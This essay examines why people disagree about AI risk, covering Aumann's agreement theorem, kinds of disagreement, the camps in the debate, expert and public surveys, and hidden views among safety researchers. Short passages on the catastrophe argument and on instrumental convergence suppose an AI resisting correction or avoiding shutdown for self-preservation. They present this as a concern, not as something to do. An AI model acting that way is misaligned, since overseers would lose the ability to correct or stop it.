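Lederman shows that sharing a prior does not guarantee agreement, because the two people must also have common knowledge of which prior they share. Suppose Ann and Ben have each privately tested the same AI model, and Ann says there is a 30 percent chance that it is dangerous. If Ben knew that she shared his prior, he could infer that her test went badly. But if he thinks she may have been more pessimistic than he was before the tests, she might also have said 30 percent after a test that went well. He therefore learns less about her test from her number, even if their priors are identical. Lederman constructs cases in which two people share a prior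 and have common knowledge of each other's posteriors, yet the posteriors differ.

The common-prior assumption needn't hold exactly. If two people's priors are close, in a suitable sense, then posteriors that are common knowledge must also be close. Betting offers a rough check on whether people share a prior. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey used Aumann's theorem to show that speculative trade is impossible between rational people with a common prior. If Ben is eager to take the other side of Ann's bet, she should wonder what he knows. Two AI researchers who gladly bet money on opposite forecasts are behaving as people with different priors would.

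### Updating on the evidence

The theorem also assumes that both people update by Bayes' rule, which means they discard the states that the evidence excludes and keep the relative probabilities of the rest, as Ann and Ben did with the balls. The obvious objection is that people discount evidence against what they want to believe and overrate their own judgement. Aaronson cites a survey in which 94 percent of professors considered themselves better than their average colleague.

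One reply is that the theorem sets a standard of rationality that people who knowingly disagree have failed to meet. Lederman points out that this reply greatly limits where the standard applies, though that may or may not be a serious problem for it. Scientists who have exchanged views for decades, or jurors who have honestly debated a verdict, are making about the best effort humans can, so if they don't count as rational, it is hard to say who does.

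It must also be common knowledge that both people update in this way, which is harder to satisfy than the rule itself. If Ann suspects Ben of wishful thinking, she can attribute his estimate to that and keep her own. Ben can do the same to her, so she needs a reason to think she is less biased than he is. A researcher may feel she has one when she argues with the head of an AI company, whose fortune depends on the answer. But the head of the company can make a similar point about her, because researchers have reputations and funding to protect.

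Lederman identifies two more assumptions of this kind. It must be common knowledge that neither person has updated on anything false, and that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it. The first matters more in practice. If Ann thinks Ben may have believed a false report about an AI model, she can't tell whether his number reflects something real that she has missed.

### Opinions that are nearly common knowledge

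People rarely have exact common knowledge of each other's opinions, even when they have published their estimates. If the theorem failed completely without it, we could learn little from it about real disputes.

The agreement result still holds approximately when common knowledge is weakened to common p-belief. Monderer and Samet, who introduced common p-belief, proved that if two people share a prior and their posteriors are common p-belief, the posteriors can't differ by more than 2(1 − p). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, halved this limit to 1 − p, so when p is 0.9, the largest possible gap is 10 percentage points.

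Neeman also showed by example that this limit can't be any lower. In an equivalent version, someone draws one of eleven equally likely balls, and the question is whether it is ball 11. Ann learns only whether it is ball 11, and Ben learns only whether it is ball 1. Suppose it is ball 5. Ann knows that it isn't ball 11, so she says the probability is 0. Ben can rule out only ball 1, so he says 1/10. They give these answers whenever the ball is one of those from 2 to 10, and each is 90 percent sure that it is. Their posteriors are therefore common 0.9-belief, and they differ by 10 percentage points.

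A ten-point gap can still be a serious disagreement. If drawing ball 11 stood for a catastrophe, Ann would think it impossible and Ben would give it one chance in ten. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives a similar example, in which two people put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a hundred and one in ten billion. Their estimates are close by the usual measure, squared distance, but they would be unlikely to choose the same precautions. The paper shows that people can also reach agreement by measures that give such differences more weight, again with an amount of communication that doesn't depend on how much they know.

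*Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) covers people who know only roughly what the others think. If it is nearly common knowledge that each person's posterior lies within a certain range, the gap between the posteriors has a limit that depends on how wide those ranges are and how close the situation is to common knowledge. The results also apply when people communicate over a noisy channel. So a few missed emails or unread reports can't explain a large disagreement between rational people with a common prior, which would require their opinions to be some way from common knowledge.

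### Candour and shared meaning

In a passage that Econlib quotes, Cowen and Hanson describe someone's opinion as "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". The summary is useful only if the opinion is sincere. Aumann noted that when two people trust each other, stating their posteriors makes them common knowledge. People in public arguments often have reason not to trust each other. Some argue for sport, as Aaronson observes of high-school debaters, and some keep their real views to themselves because of professional pressure.

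A Bayesian can correct for insincerity when she knows its direction. If everyone knows that company executives halve their real estimates of the danger, listeners can double the stated figures. The correction fails when listeners can't tell whether an executive is playing down the danger to avoid regulation or exaggerating it to make the product sound powerful. They then don't learn the executive's posterior, so the theorem doesn't apply.

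The two people must also be giving probabilities for the same event. If Ann puts the chance of "an AI catastrophe" at 2 percent and means human extinction, while Ben says 20 percent and means any accident that kills thousands, they may not disagree. Aaronson answers that a true common prior would include probabilities for every way of reading an ambiguous sentence, so ideal reasoners would allow for the ambiguity. That is correct, but it helps only people who already share a prior about each other's language. Ann and Ben would do better to define the event first, though people in the AI debate also dispute how to define the central terms.

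### Agreement without accuracy

Even when every premise holds, two people may agree on a number that is far from the truth. Ann and Ben settled on 1/3 for an event that hadn't happened. They couldn't have done better, since together they knew only that the ball was 1, 2 or 3. But people can also agree on a number that is much less accurate than the one their combined information would give. In an example from the LessWrong review, Alice and Bob each privately roll a fair die, and the question is whether they rolled the same number. Whatever they roll, each says the probability is 1/6. They have common knowledge that they agree, and exchanging probabilities will never change their estimates. If they told each other what they rolled, they would know the answer.

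Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such cases are rare. With randomly chosen probabilities, the two will almost certainly reach the answer they would have reached by pooling their information. The LessWrong review shows why with slightly loaded dice. If each face has a slightly different probability, from 16.4 to 17.0 percent, then someone who says "17.0 percent" reveals that he rolled a six. This doesn't help people much, because they give rounded estimates like "about 10 percent" and couldn't infer the evidence behind a more precise one. They do better to exchange their evidence and reasoning as well as their conclusions.

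People who already agree can also learn from each other. Suppose a coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side 90 percent of the time. Someone flips it twice, and Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the flips, chosen at random, without knowing whether they saw the same one. If both see heads, each is 90 percent sure that the coin favours heads. When Abigail tells Benjamin how sure she is, he should move to about 94 percent. If they then discover that they saw the same flip, they should return to 90 percent, and if they saw different flips, they should move to about 99. Two experts who give the same estimate of AI risk may have independent grounds or may have read the same report, and we can't tell which from their numbers alone.

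Frongillo and colleagues found that two people who nearly agree are also nearly accurate if one person's information is always less useful to someone who already has the other's. By accurate, they mean close to what the two would believe if they pooled their information. The fair dice violate this condition badly, because neither roll is useful alone, but together they answer the question. So does the earlier case in which a developer knows how her model was trained and a researcher knows that such training always leaves a flaw. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) proves that a condition of this kind holds only in problems that people could solve with a limited amount of communication anyway. When a problem requires more communication, the value of the action that two people agree on can shrink exponentially with the amount it requires.

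A shared prior can also be wrong. The probability of agreement within Aaronson's limit on the number of messages is calculated from that prior, and he concedes that it is hard to prove anything if the prior doesn't match reality.

### Which premises fail for AI risk

Sceptics and concerned experts still disagree widely about the level of AI risk after long discussions, so at least one of the proof's premises must fail for them. A shortage of messages is unlikely to explain this, because Aaronson's result requires so few. Biased reasoning surely plays a part, but it affects every human argument, including those that people settle.

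Among experts who know each other's estimates, the common prior is the premise most likely to fail. Nobody has seen what happens when machines far more capable than people are in wide use, so the evidence is still too weak to outweigh differences in where experts start. One expert may start from the many predicted disasters that never came, and another from what humans have done to less capable species. Sharing evidence need not bring their estimates closer. Suppose Ann starts at 20 percent and Ben at 0.1 percent, and both see evidence that is five times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds by five. Ann's odds go from 1:4 to 5:4, or about 56 percent. Ben's go from 1:999 to 5:999, or about 0.5 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about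 55.

The assumption that everyone is talking about the same event is almost as likely to fail, since even specialists use "catastrophe" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in different ways. The assumptions that posteriors are common knowledge and that people state them sincerely are more likely to fail in the wider debate among companies, officials and the public. A minister may never have given a probability, and an executive may not privately hold the view she states. Better communication can reduce those failures, and careful definitions can help people talk about the same event, but neither gives people the same prior.

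## What the parties to the AI risk debate disagree about

Two honest experts can study the same evidence and reach different forecasts because they started with different priors. People who argue about AI also use the same words for different things, want different outcomes and favour different policies. A conversation that would settle one of these disagreements may not help with another, so it is useful to know which one people are having.

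### Four kinds of disagreement

Some disputes are about the meaning of words, as when Ann and Ben meant different events by "catastrophe". Many people use "existential risk" for the risk of human extinction, but Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, point out that others use it for threats to the existence of particular individuals or communities. "Alignment" usually means getting an AI system to do what we want, but that could be what we ask for, what we choose or what is good for us, and people also want different things from each other. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defined "AGI" for a survey as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Someone who means a system that can do most office work may expect AGI years earlier without disagreeing about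 what machines will do. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared "AI safety" to "election integrity", which everyone supports because everyone can decide what it means.

Disputes over facts and forecasts remain even after both people have explained what they mean. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares what the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy said in separate interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and well-behaved AI systems to help contain bad ones. Yampolskiy argues that for AI to be permanently safe, the most complex software ever written would have to run without a bug for a century or more, and that people get no second chance after an extinction. According to Field,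 Yampolskiy puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, and LeCun at effectively zero.

People can also agree on a probability and differ over how much it matters. According to an article in Prospect, the philosopher William MacAskill asks us to consider the countless people who may live in the distant future. If there is even a small chance that AI will destroy them, he thinks preventing this should rank as high as fighting climate change. Someone who believes we owe most to people who are suffering now could accept the same small chance and still spend the money on fixing biased hiring software. Values divide people over milder risks too. Eugenia Kuyda, who makes AI companions, told Fridman that they can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't contest the measurements, but he doubts that comfort from an artificial partner is as valuable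 as comfort from a human one.

Finally, people may agree on the facts and on what matters but not on what to do. The Internet Governance Project (2026) describes two stories that American policymakers hear about AI. In one, countries must slow down and act together to keep AI under control. In the other, China is an adversary, so the United States must speed up alone and treat safety rules set in advance as obstacles. Many influential people want to believe both, and two officials who believe both can easily give opposite advice.

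If two officials disagree about AI policy, much of their disagreement is probably about forecasts, such as whether China would keep to an agreement. But some of it could remain even if they agreed on the forecasts. Suppose both think a new model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, and they agree how bad that would be. One thinks a developer must show that a model is safe before releasing it, and the other thinks a regulator must show that it is dangerous before blocking it. They would reach opposite decisions about this model.

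### How one kind gets argued as another

A disagreement about a forecast can turn into a quarrel about character. Bristow and colleagues observe that how likely people think it is that we will lose control of AI affects whether they think those who worry about it are acting in good faith. If Ben thinks the probability is negligible, a colleague who keeps talking about extinction seems to him to be neglecting real victims or helping companies advertise how powerful their products are. If Ann thinks it is 20 percent, Ben's work on biased hiring software can look to her like attending to a minor problem while ignoring a potential catastrophe. Each accusation follows from the accuser's own forecast, so neither will persuade anyone who doesn't already share that forecast.

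People often argue about values and policy as if they were arguing about facts. A campaigner who wants to help the people AI already harms may find it easier to call extinction science fiction than to say she would give it low priority even if it were possible. Her opponents then send her evidence of what the latest models can do, which doesn't address her real reason. An investor who fears that a licensing law would protect the biggest companies may insist the risk is imaginary, although his objection to the law would still apply if the risk were real. Disputes about words also look factual, as when two researchers agree on all of a model's test scores but argue over whether it counts as AGI.

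People make these mistakes partly because speakers leave much of their reasoning unstated and listeners reply to the parts they hear. Koçak and colleagues found that speakers in the podcast interviews stated more than 90 percent of their factual premises and forecasts outright, but left about 40 percent of their definitions and 43 percent of their value judgements unstated.

Debates also stall when people argue over the consequences of a disagreement instead of its source. Koçak and colleagues count seven points on which LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree, but four would disappear if the two agreed on whether AI will improve gradually.

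### What podcast guests disagree about

The same study gives the most detailed measurement so far of where arguments about AI risk diverge. The researchers used several language models to break each guest's argument on the Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026 into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. They then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, whether or not the two had ever met. In 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs, one person couldn't consistently hold both conclusions. For nearly all of these, the models identified the root disagreements, the ones that wouldn't disappear if the speakers resolved some other disagreement first.

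| What the premise is about | Average share of premises | Average share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| What words mean | about 5% | about 4% |

The two columns would match if the guests disagreed equally often about every sort of premise, but they disagreed far more than that about causes and forecasts, and far less about present facts. The top three rows make up about 85 percent of root disagreements, so most of the conflict over existential risk on this podcast concerned how the world works or will work. A forecasting study that brought sceptics and concerned experts together for months also found that values weren't the main source of disagreement.

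The pattern depends on the topic. In arguments about jobs, forecasts made up 48 percent of root disagreements, mostly over whether new work will replace lost work as it has in the past. In arguments about AI and human relationships, value judgements were about a third of root disagreements. That was more than their share of the premises, but there were too few arguments to rule out chance as the reason.

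The result on existential risk may not apply to the whole debate. Koçak and colleagues compared people who think AI may destroy humanity with people who think it won't. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so this comparison was likely to find that the two groups differ in their forecasts. It would miss a dispute over whether extinction deserves more attention than biased policing, because neither side has to make any claim about the other's topic. Fridman's guests also lean towards scientific and technological arguments, and a podcast with more civil rights lawyers might have produced different results.

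### The camps and their best arguments

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Bristow and colleagues recount that it also drew strong criticism from researchers who wanted AI companies to behave better but thought the letter neglected harms AI was already causing. Many people came to see the debate as a fight between "AI safety", which focuses on future catastrophe, and "AI ethics", which focuses on present harm.

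Dividing the debate into two sides leaves out everyone who thinks both groups exaggerate. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) was an early attempt to describe more than two. Three factions is still a simplification, but it captures much more of the argument than two sides do.

Those who fear catastrophe argue that companies are trying to build machines more capable than people without any reliable way to give them compatible goals. A machine with incompatible goals would have reason to resist correction, and might succeed. People learned to make aircraft and power stations safer by studying accidents, but this kind of accident would leave nobody to study it. They conclude that even a modest probability of catastrophe justifies great caution.

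Critics who focus on present harms reply that faulty and biased systems already affect who gets a job, a loan or a criminal record. The victims tend to have little power, and no forecast is needed to show the damage. These critics argue that companies should answer for the results because they choose to build and sell the systems. They also say that talk of superintelligence makes the companies' products sound impressive, and lets executives discuss rules for machines that don't exist yet while avoiding questions about copyright, privacy and pay.

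Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible. They argue that delay harms people too, since a medicine that arrives five years late cannot help those who died waiting. They add that with earlier technologies, people have usually found countermeasures as problems appeared. They see no reason to expect AI to want power, because engineers design it, whereas evolution shaped animals to compete and survive. They also think strict rules would mainly protect the largest companies from competition.

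On most big questions, two of these camps line up against the third, but not always the same two:

| Question | Those who fear catastrophe | Critics of present harms | Accelerationists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI need much stricter regulation? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Should the risk of extinction shape policy now? | Yes | No | No |
| Will AI soon match people at most work? | Yes | Mostly no | Yes |

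A two-sided debate can hide disagreements between people on the same side. In June 2023, LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued together at the Munk Debate in Toronto that AI does not pose an existential threat, but their reasons were hard to reconcile. LeCun was confident that engineers would solve the technical problems. Mitchell doubted that AI would be capable enough to pose such a threat any time soon, and was more concerned about harms such as disinformation.

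Several influential groups don't fit any column. Vox's *The AI industry’s civil war* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei believes AI could wipe out humanity unless companies and governments guide it carefully. Yet Anthropic builds some of the most capable models. Besides the reasons Amodei gives against a pause, the best argument for building them is that others will build powerful AI anyway and that safety research needs access to the strongest systems. National security advocates may take the dangers just as seriously, but they share Amodei's concern that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Qureshi (2026) interviewed the writer Jasmine Sun about "AI populists", who see AI as the latest way for corporate elites to gain power at everyone else's expense. In the United States, they have mostly expressed this through protests and votes against data centres. Their best argument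 is that the people who live beside a data centre or lose work to AI had no say in whether it was built.

These camps don't match political parties either. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* notes that Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren were on the same side of an AI bill. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes a campaigner who says the growing American movement of AI sceptics has "two big buckets" of concerns, acute harms and existential threats. These same concerns supposedly divided the "ethics" camp from the "safety" camp.

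### What surveys of experts can show

Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 responses, about two thirds of them from academics. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and the answers formed two clusters, which Field calls the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" views of AI. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always switch them off and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

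The clusters are groups of beliefs, however, and many people hold some from each. Field linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25, which is fairly weak. About 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures total about 121 percent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, which is a reasonable position that neither cluster describes.

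Experts and the public can agree about policy while making very different forecasts. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts for the Pew Research Center between August and October 2024. They recruited the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Over the next 20 years, 56 percent of the experts but only 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States. Yet 56 percent of experts and 58 percent of the public were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. (The exact public figure comes from *What Do You Think About AI?* in Communications of the ACM, which interviewed one of the researchers.) Majorities of both Republicans and Democrats gave this answer.

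This is common ground, but the question doesn't measure how much regulation anyone wants. Someone who wants labels on AI-generated pictures and someone who wants to ban superintelligence can both answer "not far enough". In addition, 62 percent of the public and 53 percent of the experts lacked confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed the public again in February 2026, but not the experts. By then 67 percent of Americans distrusted the government to regulate AI, and 59 percent distrusted companies, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). A 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little about AI.

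How worried AI researchers appear can depend on how a survey words its questions. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. By Field's account, roughly 40 percent put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that such questions treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hide their uncertainty, and leave no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In mid-2024 they instead asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent named existential risk, while malicious use, misuse, misinformation and jobs each came up more often. Of the 4,260 respondents to the whole survey,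 87 percent thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

The criticism is partly right. A researcher who studies image recognition has no special insight into the odds of extinction, and a single number doesn't show how unsure she is. But the low figure in the second survey doesn't refute the higher one in the first, because the first survey asked for a forecast and the second for a priority. The same researcher could think extinction has a 10 percent chance and still be most worried about misinformation, which she sees every day.

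The 3 percent also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They put alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and the disempowerment of humans in separate categories from existential risk. Adding them all together gives up to 12 percent, more than any single category on the list, though some answers may be counted twice and not all of them concern catastrophe. The team also asked whether AGI is inevitable, but didn't define AGI. About half the respondents agreed and a quarter disagreed, but we can't tell how much of that split comes from different definitions of the term.

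In all these expert surveys, the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. About one in ten of the people Field contacted responded, and O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 7.6 percent. AI has also advanced a great deal since 2024, so the levels of agreement may be out of date.

### Arguments people have met and arguments they haven't

Field also tested how well experts knew the ideas behind the warnings. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. A machine whose only goal is to make coffee still has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't make coffee when it's off. Much of the case for catastrophic risk rests on this idea. In the survey's detailed results, 21 percent of experts knew it well or fairly well, 63 percent had never heard of it or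 had only heard of it, and the rest knew a little about it. The survey's summary instead gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it.

Many AI experts who hold opinions about catastrophic risk don't recognize the name of one of the main arguments for it. Some may still know the idea, since 51 percent agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control. The safety researchers in the sample, in turn, were somewhat less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts than their colleagues.

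Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. People who knew little about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than us, were more likely to believe that we can always turn AIs off (41 percent against 15). But worry could instead lead people to read about safety. The sample also included roughly ten safety researchers, most of them from the same fellowship programme as Field, who could account for much of the pattern because they knew the terms and worried the most. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, which would explain about 5 percent of the variation in answers.

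A small experiment in the same survey gives another reason for doubt. Each participant read one of four short passages. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between the passages weren't statistically significant. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, and a sample this small could easily miss a modest effect, but telling people about an argument doesn't seem to change many minds.

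Reading more widely wouldn't close the gap entirely, because some of the arguments aren't in print. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on 17 interviews with safety experts, started from the observation that many of the field's ideas exist only in people's heads and lunchtime conversations at AI companies and shared offices. An official in another city can't hear those conversations and may not know she is missing anything.

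Other people know the opposing case well and reject it. LeCun has debated existential risk in public for years. *AI 2027* describes AI transforming the world within a few years, while *AI as Normal Technology* predicts slower change, and the two teams have studied each other's work closely. Repeating the basic argument is unlikely to persuade them.

A sceptic who has found a flaw in the argument that AI might take over can sound the same as one who has never heard the argument. If Ben tells Ann that he isn't worried about AI taking over, she can't tell which kind of sceptic he is. If she guesses wrong, she will either bore him with an argument he already knows or skip an explanation he needs. She would do better to ask him to state the argument and then say where he thinks it fails.

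## Beliefs people hold but do not state

Asking people why they aren't worried about AI helps only if they answer sincerely. In 1987 the economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's private views in public because of social or professional pressure. Suppose an engineer at an AI company is worried about the next release, but tells a staff meeting that she is comfortable with it because her manager is listening. To sound convincing, she may also have to play down the test results that worry her, which Kuran calls "knowledge falsification". Her colleagues then don't learn her real opinion or the evidence behind it.

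Pluralistic ignorance is a shared mistake about what most members of one's own group think. If the engineer's colleagues are just as uneasy and quiet, each may conclude that the others are content. Preference falsification often causes this mistake, but a group can also make it when nobody is hiding anything, such as when the subject never comes up.

People can also say less than they think, or something different, for reasons other than social pressure. A salesman might invent a safety record to win a contract. A tactful colleague might call a bad plan "ambitious", which misleads nobody if everyone in the room knows what he means. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent on Monday and 15 percent on Friday may just be unsure, which is easy to mistake for evasion.

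### How a majority can stay silent

Suppose all ten members of a company's safety team privately want to delay a release. Each thinks most of the others disagree and doesn't want to look disloyal, so each will speak up only after a certain number of colleagues have. Ann and Ben each need one colleague to have spoken. The other eight need two, three, four and so on, up to nine. Nobody will go first, so nobody speaks. Each sees nine silent colleagues and assumes they are happy with the release, even though she is silent too and wants to delay it.

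Then Ann accepts a job elsewhere, no longer minds looking disloyal, and says the release should wait. Ben needed only one person to speak before him, so he speaks next. The colleague who needed two follows, and by the end of the meeting all ten have spoken. If that third colleague had needed three, the cascade would have stopped at Ben and the manager would have counted two dissenters, even though the team's private opinions about the release were the same.

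Kuran uses the term "threshold sequence" for a list of people ordered by how many visible dissidents each needs to see before joining them, according to Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies*. Kuran's *Now out of Never* uses the distinction between private and public preferences to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised even the people who took part. East Europeans hid their dislike of their governments, which misled others about whether an uprising could succeed. Opposition could grow explosively once enough people lost their fear.

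Some people who join a cascade may not have held the view all along. The last person on the team to speak might privately favour the release but object because nine colleagues are watching. An anonymous vote would avoid this problem, and reading out the result at the meeting would make it common knowledge without anyone having to go first.

### How researchers measure the mistake

To detect pluralistic ignorance, researchers need to know both what people think and what they believe others think. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 American adults to estimate what percentage of Americans worried about climate change and what percentage supported various climate policies. They compared the answers with national polls that the same survey company had carried out that year, using the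 same descriptions of the policies.

| | Actual share of Americans | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| Support a carbon tax with the money returned to taxpayers | 67% | 37% |
| Support wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Support a Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

Between 66 and 80 percent of Americans supported the major policies, but 80 to 90 percent of respondents underestimated that support. The average estimates were all below 50 percent, so the typical respondent mistook a large majority for a minority. People who didn't know the answer might have guessed near 50 percent, but that can't fully explain averages below 50. People were no better at judging opinion in their own state. Republicans gave lower estimates than Democrats, but Democrats' estimates were also far too low.

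The supporters in this study had told pollsters what they thought, so the results don't show that anyone was falsifying a preference. Sparkman and colleagues found preliminary evidence for other causes. People assume that others agree with them and generalise from where they live, and some follow news outlets that give a misleading picture. Perceptions can also lag decades behind a change in opinion, especially when no new law has made the change visible.

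People outside the United States make the same error. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) uses a survey of about 130,000 people in 125 countries. Worldwide, 69 percent of people were willing to give 1 percent of their income to fight climate change, but people thought only 43 percent were. Powdthavee and Geiger say the evidence is mixed on whether correcting such errors changes behaviour, with the best results where the errors are large.

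An Irish study, *Misperceptions of climate attitudes among farmers and the general public*, asked 467 farmers and 1,200 other people how worried they were about climate change and how willing they were to act, and had them estimate the same attitudes in both groups. Both groups underestimated the general public's worry and willingness to act, but only the non-farmers underestimated the farmers'. A similar study of AI developers, policymakers and researchers would show which groups misjudge which others' views on AI.

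### What AI researchers think their colleagues think

Few surveys measure second-order beliefs about AI. Even Katja Grace, who has surveyed thousands of AI researchers about risk, didn't know what all her colleagues believed about it, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement in a list, then estimated what share of their colleagues would agree. Their estimates were about right for the statements about AGI. For example, 58 percent agreed that understanding AGI's possible development, benefits and risks should be a priority for the field, and respondents had predicted a similar split. Their estimates for other statements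 were badly wrong. They expected 47 percent to agree that existing techniques, given enough computing power and data, would solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17 percent did.

The researchers who were completely confident in their predictions made the largest errors, missing by 21 percentage points on average. Michael and colleagues suggest that the most vocal people may seem more representative than they are. They also warn that a young researcher may avoid a topic she thinks is important because she wrongly believes her colleagues don't value it.

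In a 2022 survey of language researchers, 36 percent of respondents thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. So this worry was already widespread among language researchers before the release of ChatGPT. But the respondents were only about 5 percent of the eligible researchers, and many had heard about the survey on Twitter. Their opinions, and their guesses about each other's opinions, may also have changed a great deal since then.

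For the other survey, reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) asked roughly 125 people who work on AI alignment what they believed and what they thought their community believed. Most didn't expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. They also wrongly expected their colleagues to see safety work as incompatible with making AI more capable. But they accurately predicted which research directions the others would find promising.

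In both surveys, researchers estimated some of their colleagues' views accurately and others poorly. The alignment researchers thought their community expected AGI sooner than it actually did, which is the opposite of what we would see if everyone were hiding their alarm. Perhaps people with dramatic forecasts talk about them more. Berg and colleagues recruited almost all their respondents through the forum LessWrong, so they may have missed researchers who don't take part in discussions there.

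### What lawmakers and the public think others think

No comparable survey of legislators or the public appears to exist. Pollsters have mostly asked people for their own opinions. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, and 12 percent wanted less. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents wanted more. People tend to misjudge each other's views during rapid change without a major new law, so Americans may well be underestimating this majority, but that is a guess based on the climate research.

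A Reuters/Ipsos poll came closer to measuring second-order beliefs. It found that most American voters thought the administration and Congress were not taking the risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). Checking whether the voters were right would require asking the officials.

Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, describes a survey conducted between April and July 2026 whose respondents included current and former officials from the executive and legislative branches. More than half thought the risk of people losing control of AI, with potentially catastrophic results, was already at or above the level they considered acceptable. Officials may therefore worry more than voters think, although these 111 people may not be typical,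 since they worked on national security and nearly all had been involved in AI policy.

The campaign group ControlAI asked British politicians to support a statement that mentions the risk of extinction from AI and calls for binding regulation. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, recalls that the members of parliament and staff who first saw the draft all said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". But more than 100 parliamentarians had signed it by February 2026, and in July Fortune (2026) put the number above 125.

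The campaign also grew like a cascade. The first supporters were the hardest to find because they saw the most risk in taking a stand, and after 40 or 50 had signed, others joined more easily. This is a campaigner's account of her own campaign, though, and existing supporters were also introducing her to their colleagues. Most of the politicians she met knew little about AI beforehand, so many of them probably formed their opinion during the briefing and had no hidden view to reveal. The early advisers misjudged how their colleagues would act once they had heard the argument.

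### The charge that safety researchers hold back

In 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who both wanted AGI development to stop, accused much of the AI safety community of lying about its views. They said too many people had told them in private that a halt would be best but was infeasible. According to them, these people therefore argued in public for milder measures and kept quiet about the halt to avoid seeming extreme. They regard hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads others as lying, whatever the motive.

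Their main example was support for responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise to match more capable models with stronger safety measures. Many researchers endorsed these policies much more loudly than they stated their private belief that development should stop. Leahy and Alfour said that politicians and others then told them they were a minority even among safety experts. On their account, each person who keeps quiet makes it harder for the next one to speak, as in the threshold example. As an easy remedy, they proposed that anyone who thinks development should stop say so in public.

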